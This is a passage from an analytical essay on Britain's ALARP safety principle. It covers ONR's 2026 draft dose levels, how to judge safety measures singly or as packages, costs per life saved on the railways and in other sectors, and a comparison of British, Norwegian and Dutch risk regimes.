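ONR (2026) did that in the draft principles it issued for consultation on 27 July. The draft renames the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels". It raises the off-site level for normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, the level for employees who do not work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv, and the off-site level for faults from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR justified the new off-site level for normal operation by the doses that existing and modern plants could cause, the accuracy of dose measurements and the duty to restrict exposure. It did not derive the level from a risk of 1 in a million. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets the level, and operators need not treat it as a target.

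Three months earlier, ONR's Paul Fyfe had told MPs that safety standards would not change, according to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 22 April. The draft leaves the legal duty and the dose limits unchanged, so ONR can say it keeps that promise. In practice, a site could give its neighbours five times the old dose before an inspector looked into it. That might be a good use of inspectors' time, but people living nearby could reasonably see it as a lower standard.

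When ONR published the draft, it was still waiting for the expert panel's findings and intended to update its risk framework once it had them. At the end of September, Wangmo reported that risk definitions were among the overdue work. The Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel has met, but it is a separate body, chaired by Lord Vallance, that oversees the reforms (ONR, *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the expert panel does not appear to have published a report, and ONR does not appear to have issued the final principles it had promised by the end of the year.

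The panel's remit also includes Recommendation 6, the presumption that broadly acceptable risks are already ALARP. Fingleton preferred this to a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which the duty would be met. If ministers adopt the presumption without saying how to add risks together, the chemical company's method of division would become much more useful to a nuclear operator, who could claim the presumption separately for each of ten activities. The presumption might also use a different dose limit from the one inspectors use. A site that gives its neighbours 0.05 mSv a year exposes them to a risk of 2.5 in a million. Under ONR's draft an inspector would leave the site alone, but the risk would be too high for the operator to call it broadly acceptable by HSE's figure.

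## Judging safety measures one at a time or as a package

A company that can divide its risks to suit a tolerability band can also divide its safety measures to suit the disproportion factor. To apply the test, an assessor has to decide whether to compare the costs and benefits of a single measure, the next measure in a sequence, or everything the company could do about a hazard.

The law does not specify whether to judge safety measures one at a time or as a package. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) quotes two passages that support different readings. In *Edwards*, Asquith referred to "the measures necessary for averting the risk", which suggests judging them as a package. Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done", which suggests judging the next measure the employer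 could have added.

### Two measures against one hazard

Suppose a hazard at a chemical plant carries expected harm worth £4 million over the plant's life. Measure A, a valve that stops most leaks, costs £5 million and removes 80% of the harm. Measure B, a water spray that keeps most leaks from catching fire, costs £4.5 million and removes 75% of whatever harm remains. The disproportion factor is 3, so the operator must install any measure whose ratio of cost to the value of the harm it removes is below 3.

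| What the assessor judges | Cost | Harm averted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | £5m | £3.2m | 1.6 |
| B alone | £4.5m | £3m | 1.5 |
| B, with A already in place | £4.5m | £0.6m | 7.5 |
| A, with B already in place | £5m | £0.8m | 6.25 |
| A and B together | £9.5m | £3.8m | 2.5 |

The operator must install both measures if the assessor judges each from the same starting point or judges them together. If the assessor judges them in sequence, the operator has to install only the first, because the second would then prevent little additional harm. The order therefore determines the remaining risk, which is £0.8 million of expected harm if A comes first and £1 million if B does. Such overlap is common when engineers use several barriers against the same accident, as AI developers do with layered safeguards.

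A team could sensibly consider the measures in more than one order. Rushton and Finch point out that ranking measures by cost-effectiveness can give a different result from ranking them by how much risk they remove. Here B is slightly more cost-effective, but A removes more harm. Many companies instead consider preventing an accident before limiting its effects, so they would start with the valve. Rushton and Finch say that a good review selects effective measures whatever order the team considered them in. In this example, a team that works down a list and recalculates the risk after each purchase cannot meet that standard.

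### Bundling and slicing

An operator who wants to avoid buying valve A can present it as part of a larger scheme. Suppose the rest of the scheme costs £8 million and averts only a further £0.3 million of harm. The whole scheme then costs £13 million and averts £3.5 million, a ratio of 3.7, so the operator refuses all of it, including the valve, whose own ratio is 1.6. An inspector can also use bundling to require equipment that would fail the test alone. If the extra equipment costs £4 million and averts £0.1 million, its own ratio is 40, but together with A the ratio is 2.7 and the operator must buy both.

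Judging the parts of a safety measure separately can make an expensive measure look cheap. Suppose the expected harm is £4 million, and a £15 million protection system consists of three parts, each of which costs £5 million and removes 60% of whatever harm remains. The whole system costs 4.0 times the roughly £3.74 million of harm it averts, so the operator can refuse it. But any one part, judged alone, averts £2.4 million and costs only 2.1 times that. An inspector who asks for the parts separately, and judges each against the original risk, can therefore require the whole system. This is even easier when nobody calculates a ratio, because each request looks modest and nobody considers the total. A long run of such requests would fit Fingleton's complaint about a ratchet.

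Operators can also split up a package of measures that depend on each other. Suppose a gas detector costs £1 million, an automatic shut-off costs £3 million, and together they avert £2 million of harm, so the pair's ratio of cost to benefit is 2. If neither averts any harm without the other, an operator who assesses them separately can refuse both.

People can do all this without meaning to. Rushton and Finch note that safety teams normally discuss one hazard or activity at a time to keep the work manageable. A measure that helps a little with six hazards may then be rejected six times because its benefit for each one doesn't justify its cost. They therefore advise counting all of a measure's benefits, including those outside the discussion at hand. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, give the example of software that checks other programs for faults. Its cost may be too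 high for the risk it removes from one system but reasonable if a company uses it on several.

### HSE's baseline rule

HSE addresses part of the problem in its note for inspectors of major hazards. Inspectors should evaluate every option, or combination of options, for controlling a hazard against the same baseline. The operator must implement all the options or combinations that are reasonably practicable, and HSE cannot accept a much cheaper option that gives less protection. The operator can stop adding measures only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction "for all possible options".

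For A and B, these instructions clearly require installing both. An operator cannot choose B and then use it to justify leaving out A in the same assessment. The instructions also rule out the £13 million bundle, because A is an option in its own right and passes.

They work less well on the three-part system. Each part alone has a ratio of 2.1, any two together have a ratio just under 3, and all three together have a ratio of 4.0. The operator must install all three if "all options" means every part that passes alone, but only two if the combination has to pass as well. HSE mentions both options and combinations but doesn't explain what to do when the results differ.

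HSE also does not say how long a baseline lasts. Suppose the operator installed A five years ago and an inspector now proposes B. Against the current plant, B has a ratio of 7.5 and the operator can refuse it, but against the plant before A was installed, the pair has a ratio of 2.5 and the operator must buy B. HSE expects operators to keep looking for new measures as technology changes, and it would be odd to assess each one against a plant that no longer exists. But if every purchase resets the baseline, an operator can avoid half the cost by buying in stages. HSE accepts that a measure it would require at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one, so two plants with the same hazard can lawfully have different protection.

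It is also doubtful that installing both measures is right. ALARP concerns the cost of any *further* reduction in risk, and at a plant that already has A, spending £4.5 million on B would avert only £0.6 million more in harm. HSE's instructions therefore seem stricter than the test they apply. HSE could reply that the operator can provide the full protection at an acceptable overall price and should err towards safety. That is a reasonable policy, but it amounts to judging the measures as a package. The baseline rule reduces the room for manipulation, but HSE would still have to defend that choice. HSE is now reviewing its 2001 general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, and could use the review to state whether measures should be judged one at a time or as a package.

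### Measures that interfere or compete

So far B has worked equally well whether or not the plant has A, but real measures can interfere with each other. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that operational safety is "not merely additive", because each new device in a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant and may create new dangers. In *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, Busby and Hughes (2003) analysed fifty oil-drilling accidents to see how barriers had failed, including cases where a design impeded other barriers.

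Suppose the spray (B) corrodes the valve (A), so that A removes only 20% of the harm instead of 80% when the plant also has B. Together they leave 4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = £0.8 million of harm, exactly what A would leave by itself, so B adds nothing. Yet A and B each pass when judged alone, and the package also passes, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 9.5 ÷ 3.2, or just under 3. An assessor would have to compare the package with A alone to discover that the £4.5 million spent on B was wasted.

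Measures also compete for money. *Are too many safety measures crowding each other out?* (Abrahamsen et al., 2018) is the main reference for this concern. Langdalen (2020) cites it in a doctoral thesis, *Contributions to risk management*, for the point that a company with limited resources may do less good than it intended if one measure leaves too little for others. If the operator's £4.5 million for B would otherwise pay for a measure against a different hazard that averts £2 million of harm, buying B after A gives up £2 million of protection to gain £0.6 million. B and the other measure might both pass HSE's test, in which case the operator would be legally required to fund both, but a company with a fixed safety budget would still have to decide which to buy first.

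Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Selvik (2020), in *On the importance of systems thinking when using the ALARP principle*, argue that analysts mostly judge measures in isolation. They say this can lead to both overinvestment and less safety than intended, because analysts overlook costs and benefits elsewhere in the system and may give uncertainty the wrong weight. For the point about uncertainty, Langdalen's thesis relies on the familiar idea that errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, so a project that seems to justify extra caution by itself may not do so as part of a large portfolio.

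The point about missing costs is sound, and the A and B example supports it. The portfolio argument is weaker when applied to safety. Langdalen himself warns that expected values can be poor predictions where losses may be very large, and that a company's procedures can affect all its projects in the same way. A company with fifty plants may also be able to average out its losses across them, which a family living beside one plant cannot do.

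### Whole systems and their parts

Menon and her colleagues at the safety consultancy Adelard examined real safety cases from several industries. They found that companies commonly argue that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP, typically without justifying the inference. The inference can fail in several ways. A measure against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning. An operator's attention may be an adequate safeguard against any one of several emergencies but not against all of them at once.

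Their fullest example is a military "system of systems", a large system made up of other systems that different people manage. One team is responsible for training and another for operations. Realistic training makes operations safer but is itself more dangerous. Suppose training at night is expected to kill 0.1 more people and to save 0.5 people in operations. A training team that has to reduce only its own risk should train only in daylight, even though 0.4 more people would then be expected to die overall. Menon and colleagues conclude that the training risk need not be ALARP by itself, as long as somebody can see both risks and the total is ALARP.

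HSE tells inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people. For example, replacing a bulk tank with drums protects a site's neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. However, HSE counts the added risk only as far as the duty-holder controls it, so the scope of the assessment depends partly on who manages what. Risk that moves between sites or programmes under different management can therefore drop out of the calculation.

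Menon and colleagues propose comparing complete designs instead of individual measures. With harm expressed in money, their condition is that a design is ALARP if no safer design is either cheaper or satisfies:

**Extra cost ÷ extra harm averted < disproportion factor**

In the example, this gives a result that neither HSE's rule nor the sequence guarantees. A plant with only B fails, because using A instead would cost £0.5 million more and avert £0.2 million more, a ratio of 2.5. A plant with only A passes, because adding B has a ratio of 7.5. A plant with both also passes, because nothing on the list is safer. The operator must therefore install at least A.

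More than one design can pass the ALARP test, and the guidance offers little help in choosing between them. Menon and colleagues describe two approaches when designs protect different groups. "Fairness in improvement" reduces each group's risk by a similar amount, while "fairness in outcome" concentrates on the group in most danger. Designs based on these two approaches may have the same total risk, so a ratio based on that total is no basis for choosing between them.

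### Choosing the best set

A regulator could settle the matter by telling operators to choose the set of measures with the best total, after multiplying the harm averted by the disproportion factor:

**Net value = (disproportion factor × harm averted) − cost**

With a factor of 3, A scores (3 × 3.2) − 5 = £4.6 million. B scores £4.5 million, the pair scores £1.9 million, and doing nothing scores zero, so the operator should install A alone.

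Another method is to list the sets that give the most safety for their cost, known as the efficient frontier, and move along it until the next step costs too much:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra harm averted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to B | £4.5m | £3m | 1.5 |
| From B to A | £0.5m | £0.2m | 2.5 |
| From A to both | £4.5m | £0.6m | 7.5 |

With a factor of 3, the operator again stops at A. Both methods give the same answer whatever order the team lists the measures in, and both show that the spray in the corrosion example is useless. Bundling or slicing measures doesn't change the answer either, provided the list includes every part and every combination.

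These methods give less protection than HSE's rule, leaving £0.8 million of expected harm instead of £0.2 million. A regulator who adopted them would have to admit that B, which passes when judged alone, is no longer compulsory. Raising the factor above 7.5 would keep B compulsory, but it would also make many other measures compulsory.

Finding the best total takes a lot of work, since ten possible measures make 1,024 sets and the analyst has to estimate how the measures in each set interact. Small changes in cost can also change the answer. If A costs £5.2 million instead of £5 million, its score falls to £4.4 million and B becomes the best choice. Rushton and Finch consider it a fault if a small change in interest rates reverses an ALARP decision, and the same criticism applies if a 4% change in the price of a valve does so. Little harm depends on this particular choice, but it could still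 matter to an operator who has already ordered the wrong equipment.

The frontier suits a new plant better than an old one. An operator who already has B cannot switch to A for the £0.5 million difference. It would have to pay the full £5 million, and the ratio would be 6.25 even if it kept both. The method also has a limited scope. *How Safe is "Too" Safe?* (Black, Niehaus and Simpson, 1979) observed that each further reduction in risk usually costs more than the last, but argued that using this to decide where to stop is valid only for one element of the economy, such as a plant.

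Steps along a frontier can be misleading when measures depend on each other. The detector and the shut-off each look worthless as a first step, so the analyst has to assess them as a single measure. A complete list of combinations would show the value of the pair, but a team that adds one measure at a time would stop before reaching that combination.

Both methods would also reduce the operator's freedom to choose its technology. Rushton and Finch say that regulators normally leave that choice to the duty-holder and ask whether there is more to do given what it chose. Under that practice, an operator who had designed its plant around B could refuse A at a ratio of 6.25. Under either method, the inspector would have to tell the operator that it had chosen the wrong design.

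## Different costs per life saved under the same duty

In *Looking Beyond ALARP*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz (2004) estimated that spending to save a life varied widely between sectors. He put it at up to tens of thousands of pounds in the Health Service, up to a million or so on the roads, many millions in the chemical industry and, at the margin, hundreds of millions in the nuclear industry. He called these figures very rough and did not explain how he reached them.

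*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) found that some American measures paid for themselves while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The measures came under many different statutes, so this spread is weak evidence about any one legal rule. In Britain, *The extent of regulatory consensus on health and safety expenditure Part 2* (Thomas, Stupples and Alghaffar, 2006) used the J-value to compare industries, and found some agreement in regulators' recommendations but very large disparities in practical schemes.

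The best British figures come from the railways. Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises a train continuously and brakes it if it is going too fast for the track or the signals. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railways installed instead, brakes trains that are going too fast as they approach signals at danger or caution. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the costs and benefits of both. British Rail's ATP would have cost £482 million and saved £32 million in damage and disruption. It would also have prevented casualties worth £25 million, equivalent to about 32 deaths at the 1994 value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £784,000. The net cost per fatality averted was therefore (£482 million − £32 million) ÷ 32, or about £14 million.

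Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*, report a third railway figure, for installing the more advanced European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) sooner once TPWS was in place. At the other extreme, local authorities have only about £100,000 per life to spend on marginal safety, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK.

| Measure or sector | Date or price year | Cost per death averted | Method |
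|---|---|---|---|
| ATP (refused) | 1994 | £14m | From Evans's totals over 20 years, discounted at 8% |
| TPWS (adopted) | 2002 | £11m | From Evans's totals over 20 years, undiscounted |
| Faster ERTMS (refused) | 2002 report, price year not given | £75m | Industry estimate, with TPWS already in place |
| Nuclear industry, at the margin | 2004 | Hundreds of millions | Kletz's rough estimate |
| Chemical industry | 2004 | Many millions | Kletz's rough estimate |
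| Road schemes | 2001 prices | £1.2m | Government's limit, reported by Kletz |
| Local authorities, at the margin | Undated | £100,000 | StrategicRISK, no method given |
| Health Service | 2004 | Up to tens of thousands | Kletz's rough estimate |

### A test of inconsistency

Costs per life saved can vary widely even when every company applies the law correctly. If the VPF is £2 million and the disproportion factor can be anything from 1 to 10, an operator's spending limit can be anything from £2 million to £20 million per death prevented. Two companies could both comply with the law if one refused a measure at £3 million per death prevented and the other paid £18 million.

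Whether the duty-holder adopted or refused the measure also matters. The law sets a minimum, so a company that spends £300 million to avert one death has broken no rule. Refusals are more informative, because a company that refuses a measure costing £1 million per death averted is in breach whichever disproportion factor applies. The clearest inconsistency would be if a regulator required a measure from one operator but excused another from a cheaper measure against a similar risk.

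Old figures need adjusting for this test because the VPF has risen. ATP's £14 million was 18 times the VPF at the time, which is equivalent to £36 million with a VPF of £2 million. The same adjustment gives about £17 million for TPWS and £120 million for the faster ERTMS. The railway decisions look consistent on these figures, since a factor between 9 and 10 would require TPWS but not ATP or the faster ERTMS. Kletz's nuclear figure is far outside the range, while "many millions" in the chemical industry could be above or below £20 million.

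A different VPF would move the range. The University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low* reports that the J-value method would give a value of life about four times higher. With a VPF of £8 million, the range would be £8 million to £80 million, which includes ATP but still not the faster ERTMS.

Evans would lower the top of the range. He points out that when Asquith spoke of gross disproportion in 1949, the only sums attached to deaths were compensation payments. The miner's widow in *Edwards* received £984, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices. The VPF in 2009 was £1.59 million. A judge thinking of sums as small as the widow's had good reason to demand a wide margin, but Evans sees no need for one now. If the disproportion factor were always 1, all three railway schemes would cost more than the law required. The Office of Rail Regulation, which then regulated railway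 safety, replied that Parliament would have used different words in the 1974 Act if it had wanted a different test.

### How firm the railway figures are

The ordering of the three railway decisions depends on accounting choices. Evans's ATP figures are discounted, but his TPWS figures are not. If ATP's costs came at the start and its benefits were spread evenly over 20 years, removing the 8% discount would roughly double the benefits and reduce ATP's ratio from 18 to about 8, slightly below the 8.6 for TPWS.

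The ratio depends as much on how the £32 million of damage and disruption is counted. Subtracting it from ATP's cost gives the ratio of 18. Adding it to the benefits instead gives 482 ÷ 57, or 8.5, which is within the permitted range even with the discount left in.

Other corrections weaken the case for ATP again. Evans thinks the 1994 estimate of its cost was too low. Railtrack, the company that owned the network, estimated in 1999 that TPWS would cost about a fifth as much as ATP. TPWS eventually cost £550 million, which implies a cost of £2.75 billion for ATP and a ratio above 30, even without discounting. Whether refusing ATP was consistent with adopting TPWS therefore depends on which calculation is used.

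The government never applied one rule to the whole network. In a written answer in Hansard (1995), the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, said that the costs of fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the network far outweighed the benefits, but that ATP or something similar might be justified on parts of it. The accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides.

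Riddington and colleagues think one of those parts was the line from Paddington to Didcot, west of London, where two serious crashes later happened. They simulated 25 years on the line a thousand times, drawing the number of accidents and the casualties at random so that a rare disaster could occur. ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in more than half the runs. The worst accident so far of the kind ATP prevents had killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. British Rail accepted that another could kill ten times as many, but it left catastrophes out of its calculation because it had no agreed way of costing them. This is a strong criticism of the original analysis, but the simulation's result depends partly on using a higher value of life than Railtrack's £1.34 million. Two crashes in a few years also don't prove that the expected number of crashes was high.

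Public concern probably explains more of the spending on TPWS than uncertainty does. Evans describes a traditional argument that railways should fit any device that can eliminate a known risk. The argument ignores cost, but it is hard to resist after a collision has killed passengers who did nothing wrong. Parliament made TPWS compulsory through specific regulations, so nobody had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence of how the railways or HSE interpreted ALARP. The case for ERTMS rested on extra capacity, which is not counted in the cost per life saved.

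### Spending under other duties

Some of the most extreme comparisons involve different laws. Thomas and Jones quote Spackman's verdict that the plants for removing technetium-99, a radioactive element, from Sellafield's waste went ahead despite "appalling" value for money. Options for removing krypton were not pursued, and their value was worse still. But the Environment Agency regulated the technetium discharges under the Radioactive Substances Act 1993, not the 1974 Act (Hansard 2004). The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett (2002), told Parliament that ministers had asked for a faster review because other countries were worried about technetium in the sea. Better relations with those countries may have been worth paying for, but cost per life saved does not measure that benefit.

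Health care is also a poor comparison. Sujan and colleagues found that it has no shared framework like ALARP for deciding how much to spend on reducing risk. In their example, a hospital team found 99 risks to kidney patients having surgery and chose six to work on based on its time and resources, without guidance on what level of risk was acceptable. Road authorities similarly choose among schemes within a budget, and a scheme that costs £100,000 per life saved can still go unbuilt.

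Kletz describes one hospital case that does fall under the same duty. When HSE became responsible for workplaces other than factories, its inspectors found hospital oxygen pipelines below the standard they would have required in industry. Staff replied that the money needed to upgrade them would save more lives if spent on patients. HSE didn't dispute this or insist on immediate action, but said the pipelines could not stay as they were indefinitely. The hospital's argument was a good one, but since HSE holds that a lack of money is no excuse, a factory with the same pipes could fairly have complained of inconsistency.

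### The reactor and weapons-site cases

The first of Fingleton's three nuclear cases is the dispute over the fuel pool in Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Besides the 230-metre ramp, the alternatives to the original layout included dual lifting systems and major redesigns of the building. Fingleton calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, so the waste was in the time and money spent reaching that decision, and the decision itself is not evidence of excessive protection.

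In the second case, the same reactor's designers added high-efficiency filters during the assessment to the ventilation exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton says this expensive change reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 millisieverts a year, or an annual risk of death of 5 in a billion under the standard model. If 10,000 neighbours each received the full reduction for 60 years, the filters would avert 0.003 deaths, worth £6,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require spending only £60,000.

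Fingleton does not give the cost of the filters, but if it were £1 million, they would cost over £300 million per death averted, close to Kletz's figure for the industry. They might also catch radioactive material after a fuel-handling accident, a benefit the case study doesn't mention. Without that benefit, the filters are a clear example of spending more than ALARP requires.

In the third case, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake controls on a new facility. The regulator agreed, saving about £94 million and nine months. Fingleton does not say how many deaths the original controls would have averted. Counting only deaths, and using a factor of 10, those controls would have been compulsory only if they averted at least 4.7 expected deaths. The case shows that an operator can sometimes greatly reduce the cost of complying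 by arguing with the regulator, so what a company spends may reflect its willingness to argue as much as its legal duty.

Another operator told the taskforce that it had rejected a modular construction method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked it about the method.

The government had asked Fingleton to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster and at better value without compromising safety, and the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. A review with that brief was bound to collect cases of too much protection. It also does not cite the evidence for its case studies in the text, partly so that people could speak openly. The examples are credible, but they don't show how often protection is excessive or how often operators do too little.

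### Measures that cost lives

Kletz's more serious complaint is that reducing one risk to ALARP can increase the total number of deaths. The company ICI used to send a chemical 200 miles by road as a dilute solution. Sending it concentrated would cut the cost by 80% and need fewer journeys, but the concentrate was corrosive and could injure someone if a tanker ruptured. Some of Kletz's colleagues thought that ICI should keep the dilute solution, since it could afford to. Kletz calculated that the change would prevent one death in an ordinary road accident every twelve years, and ICI went ahead. He admits that, strictly speaking, ICI had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injuries from a spill.

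At little-used railway stations passengers may cross the track on foot, but HSE required a footbridge costing several hundred thousand pounds once trains ran above a certain frequency. Local transport bodies said this made extra trains too expensive, so people who might have used them continued to drive, which is more dangerous.

These cases are mostly failures to count the deaths a safety measure causes. Suppose the £6 million measure in the earlier example averts one death at the plant but causes 1.2 deaths on the roads. An inspector who looks only at the plant calculates a ratio of 3 and may require the measure. An inspector who also counts the road deaths finds no net safety benefit, so no disproportion factor can justify the measure. Kletz wants to supplement ALARP with a check on net safety, not to replace it. He also concedes that in the footbridge case HSE seems to have applied a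 standard without applying ALARP.

A safety measure can still reduce total risk after the risks it creates are counted. Kletz describes companies that inspect rural pipelines by helicopter, which endangers the inspectors, but calculations showed a net gain in safety. Evans and a colleague tested the argument that expensive train protection raises fares and drives passengers onto the roads. They found that some passengers would switch, but that the effect on total safety would be small. An industry report on ERTMS, however, predicted that the accelerated timetable would lead to deaths as passengers moved to the roads. The danger Kletz describes is real, but somebody has to estimate it for each measure.

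### Risk passed to another duty-holder

Deaths that are another company's responsibility are harder to count. After an explosion killed 28 people at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant around a less hazardous process. The new process used phenol, which other plants made by a method that Kletz considers at least as dangerous as Flixborough's old process. Flixborough became safer, but the total hazard may have grown. Each company could still show that it had reduced its own risk to ALARP.

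Regulators can make the same mistake. Kletz once sat on a nuclear safety committee when HSE was considering whether it might have to shut Sellafield's reprocessing plant to protect the workers. A shutdown would have led power stations to burn more coal, so he asked whether anyone had counted the extra danger to miners. The chairman said that counting it would be going too far.

Fingleton finds the problem throughout defence and decommissioning, where a delay to safety improvements at a dockyard could endanger submarine crews at sea. He recommends that one body in each field consider the whole portfolio, with the Ministry of Defence covering warheads and submarines and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority covering old sites. This could work where one public body already directs or pays for most of the activities. It would not have helped at Flixborough, and no such body has authority over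 both a railway and the passengers who leave it to drive. For the railway case, Kletz quotes a railway safety chief who wanted Parliament to forbid regulatory action on the railways unless it produced a net safety benefit across all forms of transport.

### Whether different deaths can have different values

Some differences in spending may be deliberate and fair. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff notes that about two-thirds of the people who die on the railways are suicides, and that trespassers are the next largest group. The industry is probably willing to spend more to protect passengers, staff and child trespassers than adult trespassers, but it avoids announcing different values for fear of seeming to think some lives matter less.

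Wolff defends the practice by appealing to responsibility. Parents spend more on their children's safety than on their own, partly because they are responsible for them. A railway likewise has a special responsibility to its passengers and staff, while an adult who walks onto the track shares responsibility for what happens. Evans cites survey research for the rail industry that offers some support, recommending a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) 60% lower for adults who behave irresponsibly. The same researchers found no reason in any of their three major studies to spend more on preventing each death merely because an accident was large.

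Responsibility may also explain why people demand more protection from industry than from nature. Wolff borrows an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which an asteroid strike has a 1 in 250,000 chance each year of killing 1.5 billion people. That is 6,000 expected deaths a year, which at $2 million each would justify spending $12 billion annually. The US government was spending $3.9 million on tracking large objects, or $650 per expected death. Wolff doubts that people would be so relaxed about a new kind of power station with the same risk. Nobody has to build the power station, and its profits could pay for safety.

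These are good reasons for some variation, but they do not explain the size of the differences. If the VPF for trespassers is 60% lower than for passengers, the passenger VPF is two and a half times as high. Kletz thinks even a tenfold difference might be defensible, because some deaths are more unpleasant than others. But his estimates for roads and nuclear power differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

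Wolff would make any premium explicit by pricing small risks instead of lives. With a VPF of £1 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person is worth £1. A railway might announce that it would pay £3 to remove that risk for a passenger. At that premium, the ratio for TPWS would fall from 8.6 to 2.9. An inspector who then applied a factor of 3 would need a reason other than the railway's responsibility to its passengers.

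## How British, Norwegian and Dutch regulators differ

Companies may also spend different amounts on safety because they work under different laws. Britain, Norway and the Netherlands all limit risk and can expect companies to reduce it below the limit, but they leave different parts of the decision to judgment. Comparing them helps to show how much of the vagueness is in the idea of reasonable risk reduction and how much is only in the British version.

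### Limits, duties and courts

In Britain the limits are only guidance, and the legal duty is to reduce risk to ALARP.

Norway's petroleum rules, which also cover some onshore plants, require each operator to set its own upper limits on risk, called acceptance criteria. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* requires criteria for risk to the operator's workers, the loss of main safety functions such as usable escape routes, acute pollution and damage to third parties. The Authority's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles* requires the operator to meet these criteria "regardless of costs", and then to reduce the risk further unless the cost is "significantly disproportionate" to the reduction. If the operator knows too little about the effects of a solution, it must choose one that reduces the uncertainty.

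The Netherlands sets its limit for individual risk in law, and since January 2024 that limit has been in a decree under the Environment and Planning Act. At ordinary housing, the yearly risk of death from a hazardous site may not exceed 1 in a million, calculated for a hypothetical person who is there day and night without protection. Dutch ministers derived the figure in the 1980s from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the age group least likely to die. About 1 in 10,000 of these children died each year, and ministers allowed hazardous sites to add 1% to that risk.

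Dutch law treats group risk, the chance that one accident kills ten or more people, as a matter for judgment. The authority that grants the permit or plans the surrounding land has to consider it and explain its decision. For many years authorities used a guide value that falls with the square of the number of deaths:

**Guide frequency per year = 1 ÷ (1,000 × deaths²)**

For 50 deaths this gives 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's 1 in 5,000. But an authority could allow a risk above the guide value if it gave reasons, whereas HSE regards a risk above its figure as intolerable. The 2024 rules direct the authority's attention to zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors.

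| | Britain | Norway (petroleum) | Netherlands (near hazardous sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | HSE | The operator | The government |
| Whether it binds in law | No, though the duty to reduce risk does | Yes, once the operator has set it | Yes for individual risk, no for group risk |
| When cost is an excuse | When grossly disproportionate | When significantly disproportionate, but only within the limit | Never above the individual limit |
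| Who has to justify the decision | The operator | The operator | The public authority, using the operator's risk analysis |
| What courts do | Decide whether the operator did enough, often after an accident | Review the regulator's orders, normally after an appeal to the ministry | Review permits and land-use plans, often because neighbours object |

### One plant under three regimes

Suppose a gas terminal exposes people at the nearest house to a 5 in a million risk of death each year, and a £6 million measure would halve that risk. Suppose also that no accident there could kill ten people, so the rules on large accidents do not apply.

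In the Netherlands the measure would not be enough, whatever it cost, because it would leave a risk of 2.5 in a million, still above the limit. The operator would have to cut the risk to a fifth of its present level, or somebody would have to buy the house and move the residents. Dutch rules have been more lenient about isolated houses, where an authority may depart from the limit if it has good reasons.

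In Britain the risk is in the tolerable band. Unless good practice determines whether the measure is required, the answer depends on how many people the measure protects, which can't be worked out from the risk at one house. Halving the risk for 30 years averts 0.000075 deaths per neighbour, worth £150 at a VPF of £2 million. If every neighbour faces the same risk, the disproportion ratio is 40,000 divided by the number of neighbours. For a family of four the ratio is 10,000, and the operator can refuse the measure. For about 13,300 people it is 3, as in the earlier example.

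If the disproportion factor is 1 at HSE's lower limit and 10 at its upper limit, the three curves described earlier give factors of about 1.4, 2.2 and 4.1 for this risk. Under all three curves, an operator with more than about 29,300 neighbours must install the measure, and one with fewer than about 9,700 can refuse. Between those numbers, whether the operator must install it can depend on which curve the inspector uses.

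In Norway the operator's own criterion comes first. If the operator has set a limit of 10 in a million for third parties, the terminal passes and the operator can consider cost. If the limit is 4 in a million, the operator must install the measure or find another way to comply, whatever the cost. If the limit is 2 in a million, the terminal fails even with the measure.

An operator that meets its own criterion still has to decide whether £6 million is significantly disproportionate, and the rule gives no factor for deciding this. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority also describes the duty as reducing risk where possible "without unreasonable cost or drawback", which sounds less demanding. Two Norwegian assessors considering 13,300 neighbours and a ratio of 3 could disagree for the same reason as two British ones.

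The Dutch regime looks strictest here because the risk is above its limit. At 0.9 in a million, the terminal would comply with the individual limit even if a £10,000 measure could halve the risk. Dutch operators of major-hazard sites have other duties, including one under EU rules to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, but deciding whether the £10,000 measure is "necessary" again takes judgment. A Norwegian operator would have to consider the measure however low the risk. A British operator would have the same legal duty, but HSE would not normally press for the measure.

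### Ale's comparison of Britain and the Netherlands

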